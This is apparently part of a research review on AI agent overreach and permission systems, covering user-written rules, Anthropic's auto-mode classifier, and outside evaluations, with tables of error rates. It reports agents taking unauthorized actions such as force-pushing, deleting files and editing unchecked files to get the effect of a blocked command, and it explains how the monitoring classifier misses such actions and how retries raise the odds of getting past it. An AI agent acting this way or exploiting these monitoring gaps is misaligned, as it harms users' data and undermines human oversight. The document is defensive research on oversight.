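Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people with no professional software background act as the principal and supervise a simulated assistant through a scripted day of 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of the actions, such as booking a ride to the airport. The other 7 were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading the user's private messages.

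Each participant used one of three systems. In the first, participants approved or refused every action. In the second, a language model had cleared 8 actions in advance and left the other 10, including all 7 cases of overreach, to the participant. In the third, participants wrote their own rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information.

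| | Approving each action | Review by a model | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach let through | 40.3% | 46.1% | 60.4% |
| Prompts per participant | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

After adjustment, participants with their own rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than those who approved each action (95 percent interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than those with model review (3.2 to 25.8), but this difference was no longer statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. The rules reduced the number of prompts but did not reliably save time.

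Of the 140 rules, 114 were "ask" (which postponed the decision), 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". The "ask" rules referred 199 of the 245 overreach actions in this group to the participants, who approved 133. Another 15 ran automatically under "allow" rules, so participants had approved 133 of the 148 that went ahead.

Participants with "never" rules did not receive prompts in those categories, so the people who did answer may have been more lenient. That can't fully explain the result, because the 60.4 percent also counts the actions that "never" rules blocked. Yan also recruited some participants later, for the rules group only. In the original randomized sample, which had only 16 people in the rules group, the gap between that group and the group that approved each action was 25.0 points.

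These approvals were not necessarily all mistakes. Yan labelled an action as overreach if the assigned task didn't call for it, but a principal can authorize something new by agreeing to it. For example, all 31 participants in the rules group who were asked about phoning the airport to confirm the flight approved the call, as did 30 of the 34 who reviewed every action. Other approvals are harder to defend. Before the task, participants had said how the assistant should handle examples of several overreach actions. When an "ask" rule later triggered a prompt about an action they had answered "never" to, they approved it in 24 of 56 cases. They may have had good reasons to change their minds, but the open-set proposal treats such decisions as reliable labels.

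Five of the 18 actions, such as adding the trip to the calendar, belonged to none of the four categories and ran automatically. All five were required, so the study didn't test overreach outside the categories. The same interface might have let an assistant change the user's password without a prompt, because doing so doesn't spend money, send or delete anything, or necessarily involve reading private information.

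Yan also built a prototype that asks the user when no rule applies. It uses a language model to assign each software tool to a category, which introduces errors. In a simulation with a "never" rule for each type of action, the prototype failed to block 14 percent of the tools it should have blocked and wrongly blocked 4 percent of the others. The model's confidence was little help in finding these mistakes. Sending doubtful cases to the user only reduced the share of missed tools from 14 percent to 11 percent.

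### How auto mode decides

Claude Code originally asked users to approve commands and changes to files, and they accepted 93 percent of the prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Auto mode replaces most of these prompts with three tiers:

1. Actions on a list of safe tools, such as reading or searching files, go ahead. So do actions that the user's own narrow rules allow.
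2. Edits to files inside the project go ahead, since the user can review them later through version control.
3. A classifier, itself a language model, checks everything else, including commands to the operating system and requests to websites.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which might lead it to approve an action wrongly, or tool outputs, which might contain planted instructions. It checks each action against more than twenty blocking rules, then a list of exceptions, and then what the user has authorized. It treats anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. For instance, a request to "clean up my branches" (separate lines of work on the same code) doesn't authorize deleting a batch of them. Auto mode therefore denies by default when it interprets consent, but the first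 two tiers permit entire kinds of action in advance.

The check has two stages. A fast filter, instructed to err toward blocking, screens every action in the third tier, and a slower stage uses reasoning to review the ones the filter flags. Anthropic tested the stages on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions and on 52 real actions in which the agent had overreached.

| | False rejections (10,000 actions) | False acceptances (52 actions) |
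|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage makes auto mode far less disruptive but lets more overreach through. The 17 percent is imprecise because it represents about 9 of only 52 actions, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 9 to 30 percent. The 52 actions also came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so they include no overreach that went unnoticed.

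Anthropic doesn't say how common overreach is. Suppose it accounts for 1 action in 1,000. In 10,000 actions, auto mode would block about 8 of the 10 overreaching ones, miss 2, and wrongly block about 40 others. Because of the base-rate effect, only about one block in six would be correct.

After a false rejection, the agent usually has to retry only once, but allowing retries also gives an unauthorized action more chances to get through. If the errors were independent, at least one of three unauthorized attempts would get through 43 percent of the time. Auto mode limits retries by stopping the agent after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. The actual rate could be much lower than 43 percent, because auto mode also instructs the agent not to work around a refusal, and similar attempts probably get similar decisions.

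In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, it treated "Clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of changes) as permission to force-push, which overwrites the history of the shared code. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the classifier extended that approval too far. Anthropic also tried a version that saw only the agent's actions, without the user's messages. It had the fewest false acceptances but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

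### Auto mode and human reviewers

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares auto mode's classifier with people. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers coding tasks in a test environment and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6 percent), while auto mode blocked 937 (89 percent). Auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers refused 6 that auto mode allowed. Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands shown early in a session and about 5 percent of those shown after 50 or more prompts.

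This is strong evidence that people overlook dangerous commands in a long series of prompts, though the testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose. The test is less informative about auto mode's main weakness because the commands were clearly dangerous, whereas in most of the misses Anthropic had examined, the classifier misjudged consent. Anthropic also reports no false rejections for this comparison.

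Participants in Yan's study who had to review every action refused about 60 percent of the overreaching ones, a much higher share than the testers refused. They reviewed only 18 actions, described in plain language, and had no other task. The testers were busy programming and had to recognize a dangerous command among routine ones. Either difference could explain much of the gap.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety system had flagged. A serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with auto mode. Users chose the mode themselves, so they may have used manual approval for riskier work.

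Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from August 14, 2026. In October it announced that most of its other Claude apps would follow. It still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

### Tests by outside researchers

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode in April on 128 prompts with an unclear scope. The prompts covered four routine jobs: deleting old branches, cancelling jobs on a computing cluster, restarting services and removing stored files. Each environment contained targets the user had authorized and similar ones the user had not. For example, a job for ticket 4812 might be next to one for ticket 4819.

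The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something. Auto mode accepted 81.0 percent of the unauthorized actions (95 percent interval 73.8 to 87.4) and rejected 19.8 percent of the authorized ones. The classifier never checks edits to project files, which made up more than a third of the actions. When the usual command for a job was missing, the agent often achieved the same effect by editing the file that recorded the jobs or stored objects. Among the 160 actions that the classifier checked, auto mode still accepted 70.3 percent of the unauthorized ones and rejected 31.9 percent of the authorized ones.

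Ji and colleagues caution that these rates aren't comparable with Anthropic's 17 percent, because they deliberately placed authorized and unauthorized targets close together. In open-set terms, their unauthorized actions are near unknowns. The classifier was somewhat stricter where mistakes would do more damage, but the added strictness mainly blocked authorized work. False acceptance fell from 88.1 percent in low-risk environments to 74.7 percent in high-risk ones, while false rejection rose from 9.2 to 34.8 percent.

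Other false acceptances occur because the check can't determine what a command will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a standard command that clears out old build files. In one project it deletes only those files, but in another the project's settings make it delete the source code. A check that receives only the user's messages and the command can't distinguish the two cases.

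Caper, a system by Wu and colleagues, first runs each command in an isolated copy of the project and gives a language model a summary of the effects. If the model rejects the command, Caper restores the previous state. On 682 programming tasks, harm occurred in 6.7 percent of runs with Caper and in 14.8 to 21.2 percent with six existing systems. One of the six used the rules from Anthropic's auto mode but another company's model as the classifier, so the study did not test the product Anthropic ships.

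Caper's advantage was larger on tasks where an ordinary-looking tool concealed the harm. The harm rate was 7.8 percent with Caper and at least 35.3 percent with the others. Caper blocked only 1.0 percent of matching tasks in which the tool was harmless. Its method works only for effects that a system can undo, so it does not cover sending an email or a payment.

After Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into real coding sessions, Anthropic also gave its classifier more context, such as whether a code repository is public. The share of the artificial attacks that the classifier missed fell from 12 to 7 percent.

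### Novel cases or misread consent

The reported error rates differ enormously, mainly because the researchers chose their cases in different ways.

| Evidence | Who decides | Unauthorized actions let through | Authorized actions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, tasks based on known failures | The agent | 19.2% of runs | Not measured |
| Yan, approval of each action | Participants | 40.3% | 5.9% |
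| Anthropic, real overreach | Auto mode | 17% | 0.4% |
| Anthropic, planted dangerous commands | Auto mode | 11% | Not reported |
| Anthropic, planted dangerous commands | Paid testers | 86.4% | Not reported |
| Ji and colleagues, near neighbours | Auto mode | 81.0% | 19.8% |

Open-set methods do little to prevent actions that are familiar but unauthorized, as the earlier two-by-two table showed. Their usefulness therefore depends on whether agents overstep because they fail to notice that a case is new or because they misread the principal's consent to a familiar kind of action.

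Most of the evidence concerns misread consent. Anthropic's review of the misses is direct evidence of it, although there were only about nine misses if they came from the 52 test actions. Ji and colleagues' test also used routine jobs and varied which targets the user had authorized. One of their results fits less well, because false acceptance showed no clear trend as the requests became vaguer. It should have risen steadily if vague wording were the main problem, but their test was too small to settle the matter.

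The best experimental evidence comes from Qu and colleagues, who gave agents pairs of prompts that were identical except for a passage stating what the user had consented to. In one task, the agent tidies a folder containing junk files and the only copy of a set of passwords. Claude Code's rate of overstepping on the paired tasks was 17.1 percent without the passage and zero with it. The files and the job were the same in both versions, so novelty can't explain the difference. But the passage also spares the agent from inferring what it is authorized to do, so the result doesn't show how the agent would handle a new kind of action under equally clear consent.

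None of these studies varies novelty independently of other factors. AuthorizationBench includes tasks in which the software no longer works as its documentation describes, but its main comparison of pressures is between malicious and ordinary ones. In Yan's study, the actions outside every category were all harmless. Failures caused by novelty could therefore be common without showing up in any of the results.

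An experiment would have to vary both the novelty of the action and the evidence of consent to separate the two explanations. *SNARE* (2026) does part of this by combining each type of overreach with prompts that permit the action, forbid it or don't mention it. A fuller design would also give the agent a record of approved actions, then test it on unauthorized actions that are either similar to the approved ones or very different from them. Half of the prompts would contain a misleading sign of consent, such as approval of something similar.

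Suppose the false acceptance rate is 5 percent for familiar actions without a misleading sign. If the rate rises to 30 percent whenever the sign is present, for both familiar and novel actions, the agent is misreading consent. If it rises to 30 percent for novel actions whether or not the sign is present, the agent is failing to respond to novelty. If it rises only when the action is novel and the sign is present, the two problems interact.

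The novel actions in the experiment should use invented tools, because nobody knows exactly which actions a language model encountered in training. The agent should also receive a description of what each action will do. Otherwise, a mistake caused by a hidden effect, like the one in Wu and colleagues' example, could be mistaken for a failure to notice novelty. Each condition also needs authorized actions, because without them an agent that refused everything new would appear to make no errors. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference between false-acceptance rates of 10 and 20 percent, the experiment would need about 200 separate tasks per condition, nearly four times the 52 cases of real overreach in Anthropic's test.
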